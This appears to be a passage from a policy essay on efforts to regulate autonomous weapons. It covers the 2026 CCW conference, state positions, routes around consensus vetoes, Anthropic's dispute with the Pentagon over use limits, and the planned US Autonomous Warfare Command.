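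Cheap weapons weaken the incentive further. If drones cost a few hundred dollars each and fly where there are no friendly troops, their owner may not mind that many miss. International rules are therefore most needed for limits that protect enemy civilians, but armies resist those limits most.

### What states decided in November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to launch negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The count comes from a campaign, and being open to negotiations is a weak commitment, but no one seriously disputes that most governments at the conference favoured binding rules.

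In the early hours of Saturday 21 November 2026, the conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not give a mandate to negotiate one. The CCW's expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the group to work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

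The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome of the Geneva talks "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start in 2026.

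The new mandate is a modest advance because the experts must now draft an instrument rather than only formulate its elements. But they could spend two years on it and produce another non-binding text.

The United States favoured voluntary norms and had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported. This position predates the current administration. In 2021 an American official proposed a non-binding code of conduct in place of a treaty, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty negotiations were likely to fail while states disagreed so fundamentally. The spokesperson wanted states to clarify first how existing law applies, starting from a proposal by the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. That argument was reasonable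 in 2023 but is weaker now that the expert group has agreed on a definition and a set of control measures.

Russia contends that existing law already governs these weapons. It raised procedural objections at the conference and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. But according to a United Nations transcript, it told a General Assembly committee that it wanted more states to join the CCW and welcomed the expert group's work. Russia has an interest in keeping the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto.

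China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its 2022 description of unacceptable weapons is so narrow that a ban based on it might cover very few weapons that an army would buy. If a binding text used that description, China could therefore accept it more easily than the United States could.

European governments have taken different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the proposal for a binding protocol, while Britain joined the American proposal of 2022. In September, Norway wanted people to be able to act on their judgements while a weapon operates, which goes further than many of its NATO allies would.

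### How consensus weakens a text

Any party can block a decision, so a government that would be content without one can wait while governments that want a result have to keep offering concessions as the deadline approaches.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this worked on the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so this is one side's account. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the main parts of the seven states' proposal in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced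 "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but it is also a convenient claim to make in late-night talks, because other delegations can't check it.

The expert group's text had lost provisions in much the same way at the September session. On the last day, three diplomats told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt.

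A CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so the United States and Russia could stay out of one that other states wrote. Opponents still have a reason to block a protocol, because a widely supported treaty could affect them even if they didn't join. Allies might refuse to host weapons that the treaty forbids, banks might stop lending to the manufacturers, and each civilian death would bring questions about why the government had not signed. In the terms of the earlier table, other states' rules can raise c even for a state that rejects them.

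The one real advantage of consensus is that a rule the United States, Russia and China all accept applies to the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty have to decide how much they would weaken it to get that agreement.

### Routes around the veto

One option would keep the work within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the other parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference open to every state must follow. In September, Automated Decision Research counted 70 CCW parties that supported negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text.

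So there seem to be enough votes for the majority needed to start the conference, although some of those governments might not want to override Washington. The larger problem is that one state could probably still block its result. Article 8 also says that states must adopt new protocols the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN members and decides by vote. In December 2024 it called for informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Such resolutions pass by large majorities partly because they require little of states. Stop Killer Robots complained that the next year's resolution merely encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" and did not require more informal consultations,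 but the United States still voted against it.

The Arms Trade Treaty is the most useful precedent for taking a text blocked in a consensus forum to the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the conference that had drafted the treaty. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia has never signed. The United States signed but never ratified, and renounced its signature in 2019. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020, which shows that a major power can still join a treaty adopted without consensus years later.

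Willing states can also write a treaty outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to draft one themselves. They finished in September 1997. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled in 2006, and states adopted that treaty in May 2008. About 160 states now belong to the landmine treaty and more than 110 to the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

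Both treaties changed behaviour beyond their membership for a time. Members of the mine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, partly because of the political climate. But Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

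| Route | Who can start it | Can one state block the text? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | Already has a mandate | Yes | A vague or non-binding text |
| CCW conference under Article 8 | A majority of parties | Probably | A veto at the end |
| General Assembly | A majority vote | No | Major military powers stay out |
| Separate treaty | Any group of willing states | No | The same, and fewer members at first |

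Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict by treaty than mines. Many generals thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, but few now think that about drones that keep working under jamming. Compliance is also harder to check, because an autonomous mode may be a software setting, whereas inspectors can count mines in a warehouse. A separate treaty would therefore probably attract mostly states that have few such weapons. A ban limited to weapons that target people might win wider support, because it would let armies keep their missile defences and radar-hunting drones.

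Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. Leaving now might save two years, but the United States, Russia and China have all accepted the same definition in the CCW, which is a reason to stay for a while. Supporters of a stronger text could take part in the expert group's work while preparing to put that text to a vote in the General Assembly at the end of 2028. This would also improve their position in the CCW, because Russia would gain less from a veto if the other states were ready to adopt the text somewhere else.

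### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can try to set their own limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label can shut a company out of defence contracts, and Congress created it mainly for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems.

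Courts have ruled differently on the two designations, which the Pentagon made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The California ruling does not remove the designation that the appeals court upheld, because it concerns a different law.

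The government argues that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how to fight, within the law, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's board. A supplier that can alter or withdraw its model might do so in the middle of an operation. If every supplier attached its own conditions, a commander might have to consult lawyers about a dozen contracts before using one system.

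Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A developer often knows better than its customer how its software fails. A more general argument is that a company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers dangerous, particularly when legislators have not yet set rules.

The government is right that no company should be able to switch off a weapon that soldiers are relying on. But it could avoid that danger without punishing a company that states its conditions openly. It could buy from someone else or insist on a copy that the supplier cannot change. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a limit in a private contract can disappear when the contract or the management changes, and the public may never see its wording.

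Suppliers also face a problem similar to the states'. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed, so one company's refusal may change who supplies the software more than what the armed forces do with it. Other companies will also have noticed that the designation has made refusing riskier.

Supplier limits work only where the supplier can see or control what its customers do. Nvidia cannot control a small computer that a reseller has shipped to Russia, and nobody can withdraw a model that an army has copied onto its own machines. As buyers, defence ministries have more influence. A ministry can require an abort circuit and a mission recorder in a contract. Every bidder then faces the same cost, so a company that builds safer munitions no longer loses the sale to a cheaper rival that leaves those parts out.

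### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the timetable

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct forces from several services. This one is meant to unite the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer and speed up their use of uncrewed systems. Many of those systems will be remotely piloted or unarmed, but the command will also influence how quickly autonomous weapons reach units.

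Project Agincourt is the team setting up the command. Vincent describes a memo of 30 November that told the team to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December and to confer with Congress about purchasing powers by the end of the month. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the memo says Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass a law.

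The mission statement in the memo calls for building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing, legal review or human control. Other Pentagon rules cover those matters, and a one-page schedule can't list everything, but a staff with deadlines for fielding and none for safety checks will tend to work on fielding first.

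The command is due to start work 15 months before the UN expert group's mandate expires at the end of 2028. A treaty would take longer. The landmine treaty entered into force about 17 months after states adopted it, and the cluster munitions treaty took 26 months. If states ratified at a similar pace, a binding text adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect between mid-2030 and early 2031. By then the command would have been buying equipment and training operators for about three years, and replacing the equipment or retraining the operators would be expensive.

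Rules meant to shape the command's first purchases have to come from national sources, such as the update to Directive 3000.09, the defence bill and the Pentagon's contracts. The best time to add a recorder or an independent abort circuit is before the first large orders. A requirement introduced in 2030 would mean either recalling thousands of drones to refit them or exempting those already in service.
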